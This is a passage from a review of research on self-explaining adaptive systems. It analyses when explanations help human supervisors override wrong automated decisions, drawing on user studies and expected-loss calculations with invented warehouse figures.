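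Alharbi (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *A Probabilistic Checking Model for Effective Explainability Based on Personality Traits*, extended the work from the amount of explanation to its modality, or how the system presents it. Alharbi used PRISM-games to select an explanation at runtime and added a second test system, the Stock Prediction Engine, in which a person and an automated system invest together. In simulations of both systems, taking personality into account improved the simulated person's performance and the overall utility.

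An improvement in expected utility is unsurprising if the simulated people respond to explanations according to the same trait model that the planner uses. An ideal planner could always ignore the traits, so by Good's theorem, knowing them cannot lower its expected utility. The simulations are more useful for estimating how large the improvement would be if the trait model were correct.

The guarantee disappears when the system misjudges the person. Suppose half of all operators gain 3 from a long explanation and the other half lose 1. Giving it to everyone yields an average of 1, and giving it only to those who benefit yields 1.5. If the system instead relies on a personality test that puts a fraction q of each group in the right category, the average is

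0.5 × 3q − 0.5 × (1 − q) = 2q − 0.5

This exceeds 1 only if q is above 0.75. If the test classified 70% of operators correctly, a system that adapted to personality would get 0.9, so its designer would do better to ignore the test and explain to everyone.

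## What experiments with people show

To decide whether to explain, a system needs estimates of how an explanation changes the probabilities of needed and mistaken overrides, and of how much time the explanation takes. Most experiments with people instead measure outcomes such as overall accuracy, understanding or trust. But some published figures can be converted into override probabilities. They suggest that explanations make people better at spotting errors in some tasks and worse in others.

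### Judging a robot's route

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations, which compare a robot's route with alternatives, by giving people a task similar to a supervisor's decision. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and analysed the answers of the 99 who passed their checks. Each person received a list of prices that represented someone's priorities, such as a dollar for each second of travel time. They then judged whether each of three routes that a delivery robot proposed through a building was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes in the study were the best available, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities.

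The 50 people in the treatment group and the 49 in the control group all saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusion into private rooms. The treatment group also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each.

People with explanations had 3.8 times the odds of being correct (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper concludes that they were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. The probability of a correct answer can't have risen 3.8-fold, because people without explanations were already right more than half the time.

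The paper's statistical model is

ln(odds of a correct answer) = 0.75 + 1.34 × E − 1.01 × U

where E is 1 for people with explanations and 0 for the others, and U is 1 for unsuitable routes and 0 for suitable ones. The figure of 3.8 is e^1.34. For a typical participant and a typical question, the model gives these probabilities:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects an unsuitable route | 44% | 75% |
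| Rejects a suitable route | 32% | 11% |

If rejecting a route counts as an override, the explanation made needed overrides more likely and mistaken ones less likely. With the explanation, participants were about 1.7 times as likely to answer correctly when the route was unsuitable and 1.3 times as likely when it was suitable. Within the confidence interval, the 75% figure could be as low as 61% or as high as 85%.

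The two rows are not fully independent. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference in how much explanations helped with the two kinds of route, so their model multiplies the odds by 3.8 for both. The fall from 32% to 11% therefore depends partly on the results for unsuitable routes. With only 297 answers, they could have missed a fairly large difference between the two kinds.

The explanation probably helped because it replaced a search for a better route with arithmetic. Suppose the robot proposes a route that takes 5 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and mentions an alternative that takes 4 minutes with 0.4. If a minute costs $1 and a collision costs $2, the proposed route costs $5.40 and the alternative $4.80, so the proposed route is not the best. Without the explanation, a person would first have to find the alternative on the map and estimate its collisions.

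This kind of help works when the robot has the wrong priorities. The experiment provides no figures for a robot with the wrong facts, because the participants could not check its estimates against the building.

Garlan describes the control group's tendency to agree with the robot as potential overtrust. The converted figures suggest that this group, which received no explanations, could also barely tell suitable routes from unsuitable ones. It accepted 68% of the suitable routes and 56% of the unsuitable ones, while people with explanations accepted 89% and 25%. A general warning to be more suspicious would have led the control group to reject more suitable routes as well as more unsuitable ones.

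Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.74. A combined score that counted confidence as positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to 4, so on the whole the added confidence did not go mainly to people who were wrong, which would have been harmful. But people were about as confident about unsuitable routes as about suitable ones, although they judged the unsuitable ones less accurately. Asking operators how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to identify which plans need rechecking.

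The invented losses in the warehouse example, 100 for a wrong detour that stands and 20 for a mistaken override, allow a rough estimate of how much these effects would matter. If 5% of detours are wrong, the additional needed overrides would reduce the expected loss per detour by 0.05 × 0.31 × 100, or about 1.6. Most of the benefit would come from avoiding mistaken overrides, which would reduce the expected loss by 0.95 × 0.21 × 20, or about 4.0.

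That larger part is also less certain. The participants had to answer yes or no to every route, and "no" took no more effort than "yes". A warehouse operator has to step in to object, and is unlikely to do so for a third of all good detours. If operators rarely override good detours even without an explanation, only the 1.6 remains, and an explanation whose delay outweighed that would not be worth giving.

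### Questions about a system that learns

Some self-adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones work. If a neural network stores what the system has learned, even the system's developers cannot read the reasons for an action from the network. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested XRL-DINE, a dashboard meant to make those reasons easier to understand.

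Their example is a website that can add or remove servers, or turn down a setting called the dimmer. Turning down the dimmer improves users' experience but reduces revenue. The dashboard splits the reward into user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, and shows how much each contributed to an action. It also marks the moments when the system was uncertain. In one sequence, traffic rises and the system turns down the dimmer, although the part that handles revenue keeps recommending another server. A developer who disagrees with this choice can see which part of the reward to change.

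The study asked 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, eight multiple-choice questions about the system's behaviour. They answered 76% correctly on average, compared with 21% for random guessing. On the easiest question, 94% of them answered correctly. The two hardest, with 61% and 63%, were among the questions about why the system chose one action over another and how certain it was.

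Metzger and colleagues deliberately left out a control group. They argued that engineers without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of answering, so the comparison would be unfair. But a designer needs that comparison, because the effect of an explanation is the difference between giving it and giving no explanation. The 21% expected from guessing is a weak substitute for a control group, because someone who knows how websites behave under load might do better without any dashboard.

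The journal version, *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison by dividing 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it. The engineers also reported how confident they were in their answers. This design can separate the dashboard's contribution from what engineers already know, but it still measures understanding, not the decision to intervene.

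According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), evaluations of reinforcement learning explanations often begin by asking participants how well they understand them. In one study it describes, 31 students watched videos that highlighted what a game-playing program was responding to. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests whether people can identify a program's goal, which is a more objective measure. An operator needs to know more than the goal, because a system can pursue the right goal with a faulty sensor.

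Participants' opinions are an even weaker guide. In the 2023 study, 64% of the answers about the dashboard's usefulness were favourable and 15% unfavourable. For ease of use, 53% were favourable and 28% unfavourable. Such ratings help a designer find confusing charts, but people do not always prefer what helps them most. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

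### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

Researchers who study decision aids call it overreliance when a person follows a wrong recommendation. In supervision, this means the supervisor fails to make a needed override. The opposite error, rejecting a correct recommendation, corresponds to a mistaken override.

The experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) show how explanations can increase overreliance. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. The researchers chose tasks on which the system was about as accurate as people, and it was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

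On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words that supported its answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant. On the other tasks, too, explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the confidence.

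Overall accuracy was similar, but explaining the recommended answer had different effects depending on whether the recommendation was right. When it was right, the explanation made people more accurate. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, but improved their accuracy by 5% on the book reviews. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, the explanation worked much like the green tick in the warehouse, making people less likely to override the recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

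The value of this kind of reassurance depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an explanation lowers the probability of a mistaken override by 2 percentage points. If 16% of recommendations are wrong, overall accuracy stays the same when the probability of a needed override falls by 10.5 points, because 0.84 × 2 = 0.16 × 10.5. In a warehouse where a missed override loses 100 and a mistaken one loses 20, the same explanation would reduce the expected loss only if fewer than about 3.7% of detours were wrong, even if it took no time to read. An experiment that found no difference in accuracy would not show whether the explanation raised or lowered the expected loss.

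Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand, and accuracy did not improve significantly. The LSAT explanations came from a preparation book or from the researchers, who wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. When readers get a good argument for whatever the system recommends, the argument is no evidence that the recommendation is right. Readings from a working sensor can show whether an aisle is blocked, because they are likely to look different when it is clear.

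The same experiments included a simple rule for when to explain more. If the system's confidence was above a threshold, it explained only its recommended answer. Below the threshold, it also gave the case for the alternative. For both kinds of review, the threshold was about 89%, which divided the 50 reviews equally. The system was wrong on 1 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 7 of the 25 below it. In the notation of the warehouse rule, p was 0.04 above the threshold and 0.28 below it, so the confidence score did indicate where errors were more likely.

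As intended, the rule made people agree with the system less often when it was unsure. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw only the system's confidence. The paper suggests two reasons. When the system was confident, people would have had to notice errors that nothing on the screen pointed to. When it was unsure, they had to work out which recommendations to reject, and suspicion alone did not help because 18 of the 25 recommendations were right.

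This result is discouraging for any system that uses its own confidence to decide how much to explain, but it is limited. Both versions of the explanation concerned the same text, which participants could already read, whereas a warehouse controller can show an operator a sensor reading that is not otherwise visible. Each set of reviews also contained only one confident error, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle such errors, which cause the most trouble in the warehouse calculations.

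The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A supervisor often doesn't, because after a detour perhaps nobody checks whether the original aisle was clear. The participants may therefore have adjusted to the system's reliability better than supervisors would.

### When checking becomes cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to check a recommendation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, people have no new reason to check. They suspected that this was why many earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations. In a reading comprehension task, for example, reading the explanation can be as much work as reading the passage.

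In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, people accepted the system's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, where checking an answer without help took much more effort, explanations reduced this overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow or that came with harder mazes.

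One kind of behaviour can produce both the disappointing and the encouraging results, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose catching an error is worth 100 and an operator believes 5% of recommendations are wrong. Checking a recommendation is then worth 5, so the operator checks only if the effort is less than 5.

| Situation | Effort without explanation | Effort with explanation | When the operator checks |
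|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 3 | 3 | Always |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 9 | 3 | Only with the explanation |
| Hard task, complicated explanation | 9 | 8 | Never |

The explanation matters only in the middle row. If catching an error were worth 200, checking would be worth 10 and the operator would check in every row. Even the clear explanation would then save effort without changing the decision.

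The maze experiments make it harder to separate effect from cost. If people skip explanations that take too much effort, making a text longer raises its cost and may also weaken its effect. The warehouse example assumed that the long explanation would lead to more needed overrides than the short one because it contained more evidence, but that may be wrong for an operator in a hurry.

The payment result also raises a problem for the rule for one decision, which treats the probability of a needed override, a, as separate from the loss L. Under that rule, a designer could estimate a once and use it for both cheap and valuable loads. But if people check more carefully when more is at stake, a rises with L. An estimate from an online task that pays a few cents per answer would then be too low for a water plant, although fatigue and routine at the plant could lower a.

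Another way to make people check is cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, for example by making people wait before they see the AI system's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which this reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations, but also of correct ones. By the warehouse rule, cognitive forcing is worthwhile only where errors are common or very serious.

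The explanations that helped in these experiments made an error easier to demonstrate. Someone who sees a cheaper route can compare two sums, and someone who gets a clear hint about a maze can trace the path. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the system, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. For supervision, this favours explanations that direct the operator to something they can verify, such as a particular camera, over those that only justify the decision.

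### How long explanations take

The engineers in the 2023 study by Metzger and colleagues needed an average of 1 minute 17 seconds per question. The quickest question took 46 seconds and the slowest two minutes. These times include reading the question, finding the answer on the dashboard and submitting it.

The paper's summary makes the dashboard seem faster than it was. It describes an efficiency of 0.67 as two thirds of a minute per correct answer. But the paper defines efficiency as correct answers per minute, so 0.67 means about a minute and a half per correct answer.

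A developer looking for a fault can easily spare that time, but a supervisor often can't. The captain in Palmer's simulator had about fifteen seconds between the mode change and reaching the altitude where he should have levelled off. In the warehouse, 77 seconds at the junction would cost about 7.7 with only one robot waiting, more than the 5.6 that contrastive explanations might save under the favourable assumptions above. The comparison mixes different tasks, but it shows that an explanation that works well in an experiment can still take too long to give while a robot waits.

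The model needs the additional time people take when given an explanation compared with when given none. A figure of 77 seconds can't be used to calculate that difference without a control group. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports that people took about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for an LSAT question, but these times reflect the tasks more than the explanations.

The operator may also have to wait for the computer to generate an explanation. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured this delay in a simulated bicycle-sharing system that moves bicycles between five stations. Their software produces counterfactual explanations, which describe similar situations in which the system would have acted differently. They tested four methods on 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a great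 deal.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% |

The three slower methods search through sequences of actions that could lead to a different decision. The fast one trains a neural network beforehand to produce the resulting situations directly. About one in five of the situations it produced broke the simulation's rules, such as the rule that a station never holds more bicycles than it has room for. An operator who receives an impossible example may waste time on it and take later explanations less seriously.

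At the warehouse junction, even the 35-second method would have a cost of 3.5 before the operator started reading. A designer could avoid this by using the slower methods to prepare explanations for common situations in advance. That would not help in unanticipated situations, where an explanation is likely to be most useful.

Mental workload is harder to measure than time. Before their experiment with people, Metzger and colleagues counted how many items the dashboard displayed over 62,000 time steps. They could vary the share of steps flagged as uncertain from almost none to all by changing the thresholds. A designer can therefore control how much information is shown, but counting items does not measure the effort of using them. One clear item may take less effort to use than three vague ones, or more if it raises a difficult question.

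### Differences between people

The simulations of personality described earlier assumed that traits affect how people respond to explanations. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 149 people aged 18 to 67. The participants checked the work of an AI system that labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the system highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its decision. Participants could change the label, add words or adjust how much a word counted.

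Nimmo and colleagues recorded age, gender, previous experience with AI and five broad personality traits. They compared these with how actively people looked for errors, how well they thought they understood the explanations, how well they actually understood them, and how much they trusted the system. Only age and openness, the trait associated with curiosity and interest in new ideas, were related to actual understanding. No characteristic was related to the other measures. The researchers concluded that the field should reconsider trying to tailor explanations to fine personal differences.

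Even the two links are uncertain. Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 combinations. If none were related, and each had a 5% chance of appearing significant, one would expect 1.6 false findings. The study could also have missed weak relationships. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect an effect size of 0.2, and calculated afterwards that their sample could detect one of 0.15.

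A weak relationship would still be of little use for choosing explanations. In the invented example from the simulations, a personality test had to classify 75% of operators correctly before adapting to personality was better than explaining to everyone. A trait that is barely detectable among 149 people will probably not classify individuals that well. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) also describes the results on explanations adapted to the listener as ambiguous, although such explanations are commonly assumed to improve understanding.

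Operators may still differ in how they respond. Nimmo and colleagues did not vary what people knew about the case in front of them, and an operator who saw the pallet fall differs in this knowledge from one who has just come on duty. General experience with AI is also different from experience with a particular laser scanner. The study gives reasons to doubt personality as a guide, but it does not show whether a system should take account of what an operator knows about the situation.

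The 2023 dashboard study provides weak evidence that specific knowledge matters more. Metzger and colleagues found no significant differences by degree or type of job, but with only about six participants from industry, they were unlikely to detect one. They also asked control questions about the website and the dashboard before the main tasks. The 22 people who answered all of these correctly got 82% of the tasks right, which implies about 71% for the other 32. Some of the difference may reflect how careful people were. Still, a short quiz about the system is easy to give and tests something closer to what the operator needs than a personality questionnaire does.

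### From results to parameters

Overall accuracy is the most common measure in experiments on decision aids, and it cannot provide the probabilities that the model needs. Let a be the probability of rejecting a wrong recommendation and b the probability of rejecting a right one. If 84% of the recommendations are right and there are only two possible answers, then

accuracy = 0.84 × (1 − b) + 0.16 × a

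Many different people could achieve the 89% accuracy in the beer experiment. The table shows two, with their expected losses in the warehouse, excluding any cost of explaining.

| | a | b | Loss if 2% of detours are wrong | Loss if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely objects | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| Often objects | 0.84 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 6.2 |

A system that rarely makes errors would do better with a person who rarely objects to its recommendations, while one that often makes errors would do much better with a person who objects more often. If an experimenter publishes only the accuracy, readers can't tell whether the explanation made people object less or more. Reporting how often people objected to correct and to wrong recommendations would solve this, and it needs no extra data because anyone who can calculate accuracy already knows which recommendations were wrong.

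Few studies report everything that is needed. In the table below, rejecting a recommendation counts as an override.

| Study | Needed overrides | Mistaken overrides | Additional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukkerd and colleagues | From 44% to 75%, by conversion | From 32% to 11%, by conversion | Not among the outcomes |
| *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* | Fewer in two tasks, more in one | Fewer | Only the time per question |
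| Vasconcelos and colleagues | More when the explanation makes checking easier | Not the main question | Effort varied by maze and explanation |
| Metzger and colleagues (2023) | Not tested | Not tested | 77 seconds per question, without a comparison |
| Nimmo and colleagues | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not among the outcomes |

Other parameters have to come from outside the experiments. The losses L and M depend on the warehouse or plant, and its owners can usually estimate them better than a psychologist can. The probability of error, p, is a property of the system, and experimenters set it when they decide how many wrong recommendations to include. Experiments also provide little evidence about q, the probability that an operator reads the explanation, because participants know they are supposed to pay attention. Metzger and colleagues did ask participants which parts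 of the dashboard they had used for each task, which is a step towards measuring q.

A low p may make an experiment more realistic, but it also means the experiment needs more decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an explanation raises needed overrides from 40% to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about 95 wrong recommendations. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the robot study, that takes 190 decisions per group. If 2% are wrong, as they might be in a warehouse that works well, it takes about 4,750. Both totals assume that the decisions are independent, so the researcher would need more if each person makes several.

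Experimenters therefore have a good reason to include many errors, but people who keep finding errors start to expect them. According to the formula for a fallible operator, this makes both kinds of override more likely, so operators in such an experiment may look more vigilant than they would be on an ordinary shift. A company could get more realistic figures by inserting a few known errors into months of simulator training, giving explanations in a random half of the cases, and recording each override and how long it took.

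## How implemented systems decide when to explain

Most people who build self-explaining systems have no measured override rates, so they use simpler rules than an expected-utility calculation. Their systems explain continuously, when somebody asks, or when a particular event occurs.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews the progress of this work. In April 2025 the reviewers searched four digital libraries for research published after 2000 and found 507 publications. They kept 154 after screening titles, abstracts and keywords, and 105 after reading the full texts. They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition, even though the reviewers applied it with some flexibility. Many of the others use methods that rank the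 inputs behind a classification or highlight parts of an image, which leaves users to work out the reason.

The review also sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, users can get an explanation at runtime, but the system does not offer one unprompted. At Level 2, the system detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it without being asked. Higher levels add tailoring to different audiences, then answers to follow-up questions, and finally explanations of future and hypothetical behaviour. Of the 24 approaches, 11 are mainly conceptual or theoretical, eight are at Level 1 and five are at Level 2. Only those five implement a way of choosing when to explain, and they are modest systems. One, for example, detects anomalies in the behaviour of a model car, and another adds explanations to videos from a driving simulator.

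### Requests, running commentary and triggers

Explaining on request is the easiest rule to implement, because the system only has to answer. It also avoids interrupting people who already understand, but operators who do not suspect that anything is wrong will not ask for an explanation.

Continuous explanation avoids that problem, but people may overlook the important parts. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study in which continuous explanations could overload drivers of semi-autonomous cars and distract them from their main duties. It recommends instead alerting drivers when the car starts to make a decision autonomously, when driving conditions change substantially, when the car asks the driver to take over, and when a sensor fails.

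A designer can also grade the need for an explanation, as *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) does by scoring each moment of a drive from 0 to 1. This score differs from expected utility. Passengers say they want explanations in near-crashes, so those moments should score highly, but a passenger who has half a second to react and no controls cannot use one. The same explanation might be welcome afterwards, at almost no cost.

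Much of the research on driving judges the timing of explanations by its effect on trust. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), explanations given before the car acts promote more trust than explanations given afterwards. This helps a supervisor only if trust rises mainly when the system is right. If trust rises equally when the system is wrong, the explanation discourages needed overrides, like the green tick in the warehouse.

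The warehouse example can illustrate how the rules differ. Suppose the controller can detect that 10% of reroutings are unusual, and only the long explanation is available. In warehouse A, 20% of unusual reroutings and 2% of routine ones are wrong. In warehouse B, plastic wrapping causes scanner errors every day, so 8% of routine reroutings are wrong, compared with only 2% of unusual ones.

For the on-request rule, suppose the operators who ask are exactly those who would otherwise have overridden. After reading the explanation, they override only if the rerouting still looks wrong, which happens in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. The probability of a needed override is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and that of a mistaken one is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The cost of 2 applies only when an operator asks.

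| Rule | Information needed | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explain | None | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Explain every rerouting | None | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Explain on request | The operator's question | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Explain unusual reroutings | What is usual | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Choose the best option for each kind of rerouting | Error rates, override rates, losses and delays | 2.2 | 5.1 |

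Explaining on request works well in A because about three quarters of the operators who are about to override would be making a mistake, and the explanation stops most of them. It also leads some operators to abandon needed overrides, and it does nothing about the 60% of errors that nobody suspected. With these numbers, explaining on request is better than not explaining only when fewer than about 8% of reroutings are wrong.

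Explaining unusual reroutings is the best of the simple rules in A and the worst in B, where it performs worse than never explaining. Anomaly detectors respond to rare events, so they miss errors that happen every day. Explaining everything looks tolerable in B only if operators keep reading the explanations. If they read only half of them while the robots still waited, the expected loss from explaining everything would rise from 5.3 to 6.3.

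The last row combines the simple rules. In A, the controller explains unusual reroutings unprompted and routine ones when asked, and in B it does the reverse. A designer who cannot estimate all the quantities in the model could still get much of this benefit by finding out which kinds of decision are most often wrong.

### The MAB-EX loop

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) proposes a general design in which either a request or a trigger can prompt an explanation. The design, called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), adapts the control loop of self-adaptive systems. A designer can add it to any computing system, self-adaptive or not.

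In one example, a driver approaches roadworks. A controller for the narrow stretch tells the car to stop, although the roadworks are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks free.

1. **Monitor.** The system records sensor data and commands, and possibly earlier explanations and the user's reactions to them. Here it needs the car's lane and the controller's answer.
2. **Analyse.** It decides whether somebody needs an explanation. The driver may ask for one, or the system may detect a departure from earlier behaviour, such as irregular sensor readings or a series of contradictory commands. In the example, a fixed rule calls for an explanation whenever the controller refuses entry to a car in that lane.
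3. **Build.** It looks for causes in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. It finds that another car is coming through and that an emergency vehicle has registered for priority.
4. **Explain.** It turns this result into a form that suits the recipient, using a model of what that person prefers. The driver gets a sentence, whereas an engineer might get a log file.

The explanation model can be a tree that a designer writes by hand, with an observable event at the root and possible causes on the branches. Such a tree is simple but covers only situations that somebody foresaw. Alternatively, the system can use executable rules of its own behaviour to trace back through past states. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the system can find the moment when the emergency vehicle registered. A separate learning component updates the models of the system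 and the recipient. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from its explanation model, the system cannot explain the manoeuvre until the learning component or a human expert has added it.

MAB-EX has no term for cost. Blumreiter and colleagues list filtering excessive information as future work, and *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) adds that the decision to explain can depend on the context, the user's experience with similar situations and how rare the situation is. The user's experience is a rough proxy for the explanation's effect. Suppose an explanation lowers the chance that a driver enters the roadworks anyway from 2% to 0.5% for a newcomer, and from 0.4% to 0.3% for a commuter who passes every day. If entering causes an average loss of 1,000, the explanation is worth 15 for the newcomer and 1 for the commuter. A distraction cost of 2 is then acceptable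 for the newcomer but not for the commuter.

This calculation fits most naturally between the build and explain steps. The analysis step decides whether an explanation is needed before one exists, but effect and reading time depend on what the explanation contains. The build step could instead produce several candidates, and the system could compare them with giving no explanation before showing anything. The recipient model would have to store override probabilities and reading times as well as preferences, and the learning component could update them from the overrides that the monitoring step records.

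Building an explanation also takes time, so the analysis step needs a rough calculation of whether to build one. The most an explanation can save is the expected loss under silence. In the warehouse that loss is 1 + 59p, where p is the probability that the rerouting is wrong. If building takes 35 seconds while robot 7 waits at the junction, the delay adds 3.5 to the loss, so when p is below about 0.042 the controller can skip the build step, whatever explanation it would have produced.

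### Histories that people can query and act on

Some explanations have to cover a longer period, such as why a system keeps making a choice that no longer works. *History-Aware Explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) adds to the control loop a layer that stores the system's history, explains it and lets a person change the system's priorities.

One implemented system copies data between servers to protect it from loss. It can connect the servers with as few links as possible, which is cheap and fast, or with additional links, which is more reliable. The system estimates how well it is meeting its goals on a scale from 0 to 1, with minimum targets of 0.8 for cost, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. A database records each observation and decision, along with whether the system or a person was responsible. A display updates at every time step, and a user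 can query the history at any point.

In a simulation of 1,000 steps, the network began to lose data packets at step 324. Reliability stayed mostly below its target, but the system kept choosing the cheaper layout because its original priorities favoured it. At step 646, a user considered raising the priority of reliability. The system explained what the change would do, the user confirmed it, and average reliability rose to its target. Cost and performance got slightly worse but still met their targets.

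This shows that a person can use such a history to correct a system whose priorities no longer suit its circumstances. It is much weaker evidence about timing. The relevant information was on the display for 322 steps before the change, and the simulation did not test how soon an operator would have noticed it. The people who tried the interface were the system's developers, which the paper acknowledges as a threat to its validity.

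An alert could have shortened the wait if it had used a suitable measure. In the paper, conditions count as stable when the average since the start of the run meets each target. Suppose reliability is 0.95 for the first 323 steps and then falls to 0.80. The average since the start takes 162 steps to drop below 0.9, while an average of the latest 20 steps takes seven. The 20-step average would also cause more false alarms, so the choice depends on how harmful each additional step of poor reliability is compared with an unnecessary interruption.

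Parra-Ullauri and colleagues model the operator using the same three conditions as Cámara and colleagues: opportunity, willingness and capability. But their controls work fully only if the operator meets these conditions, and their experiment assumes an ideal person who is at the workstation, attentive, experienced and under little stress. The model of content, effect and cost would use probabilities instead, so that a tired operator's help could still be worth having when the problem was serious. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work on when to explain, but object that it neither covers how to build explanations nor explicitly considers the system's history. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since a history could supply both the content of explanations and the past error rates that the calculation needs.

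Storing a system's full history is not always practical. Parra Ullauri (2022), in *Temporal Models For History-Aware Explainability In Self-Adaptive Systems*, uses software that detects patterns of events and stores only the matches when storage or response time is limited. The same patterns could trigger explanations, but the system would then neither explain nor store an error that the patterns missed, so nobody could find it later by asking.

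### Choosing decisions by what is at stake

A system could explain itself when a decision matters, rather than when an event is unusual. Gajcin and colleagues chose 100 bicycle-sharing test situations from the 306 that arose by picking those with a large difference between the best and worst available actions, an idea they took from earlier work on summarising the behaviour of software agents. They used this rule to select test cases, but a running system could use it to trigger explanations by setting a threshold for the difference.

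The gap in value between the best and worst actions measures the stakes, so it is closer to expected utility than rarity is, but the worst action may be one that nobody would choose. The simulation deducts 100 points for each missing bicycle and 0.01 for each bicycle moved. Suppose that in one situation the best transfer is worth 0, the next best −1 and the worst −500, and in another the values are 0, −90 and −100. The rule ranks the first decision as more important to explain because its gap is larger. But an operator who chose the next-best transfer instead would lose only 1 point in the first situation and 90 in the second, so the second decision matters more. A better measure would compare the system's choice with what the operator would probably do instead.

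The difference also does not show whether the system is wrong, because it is calculated from the system's own estimates of value. If the system has learned to treat a dangerous situation as harmless, the difference will not trigger an explanation.

Gajcin and colleagues also report how much their counterfactual explanations change the original situation, which affects how long the explanations take to read. They describe each situation by 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bicycles at a station. The fast neural network changes about 26 features (69%), while the slowest method changes about 12 (31%). A designer who looked only at computing time would choose the network, but an operator would then have more than twice as many differences to consider. The evaluation involved no users, so it didn't measure how long that takes.

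### What the system has to know about the listener

Several of these rules fail because the system has too little information about the person it is addressing. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) sets out requirements for a self-explaining system. The system should be able to explain before, during or after an event, and choosing among these requires models of the user, the system and the context. An explanation should also be correct and measurably help the listener understand.

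The listener in these requirements is a representative of a target group, such as the owners of a coffee machine or its maintenance workers, with that group's typical background knowledge and mental capacity. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out what the individual has just seen, such as the falling pallet in the warehouse.

Testing whether an explanation measurably improves understanding is also weaker than testing whether it improves decisions. The requirement of correctness is more useful for supervision. Leue and colleagues want explanations that follow from provably correct models, and they accept that this is difficult for models of the context, which always simplify. The warehouse controller can prove that its scanner has reported an object for 20 seconds, but not that aisle 4 is blocked. Under a strict reading of the requirement, the controller should therefore report the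 evidence, which helps an operator catch its mistakes.

The approach that comes closest to calculating when to explain uses a model of the passenger's attention. In *Optimal Explanation Generation using Attention Distribution Model*, Bairy and Fränzle (2023) predict where a passenger in an automated vehicle will look from four factors: how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely it is to provide new information, and how valuable that information would be. They build an MDP from these predictions and compute the explanation policy that minimises mental workload. The model also penalises silence, as does their later paper, *Efficiently Explained*.

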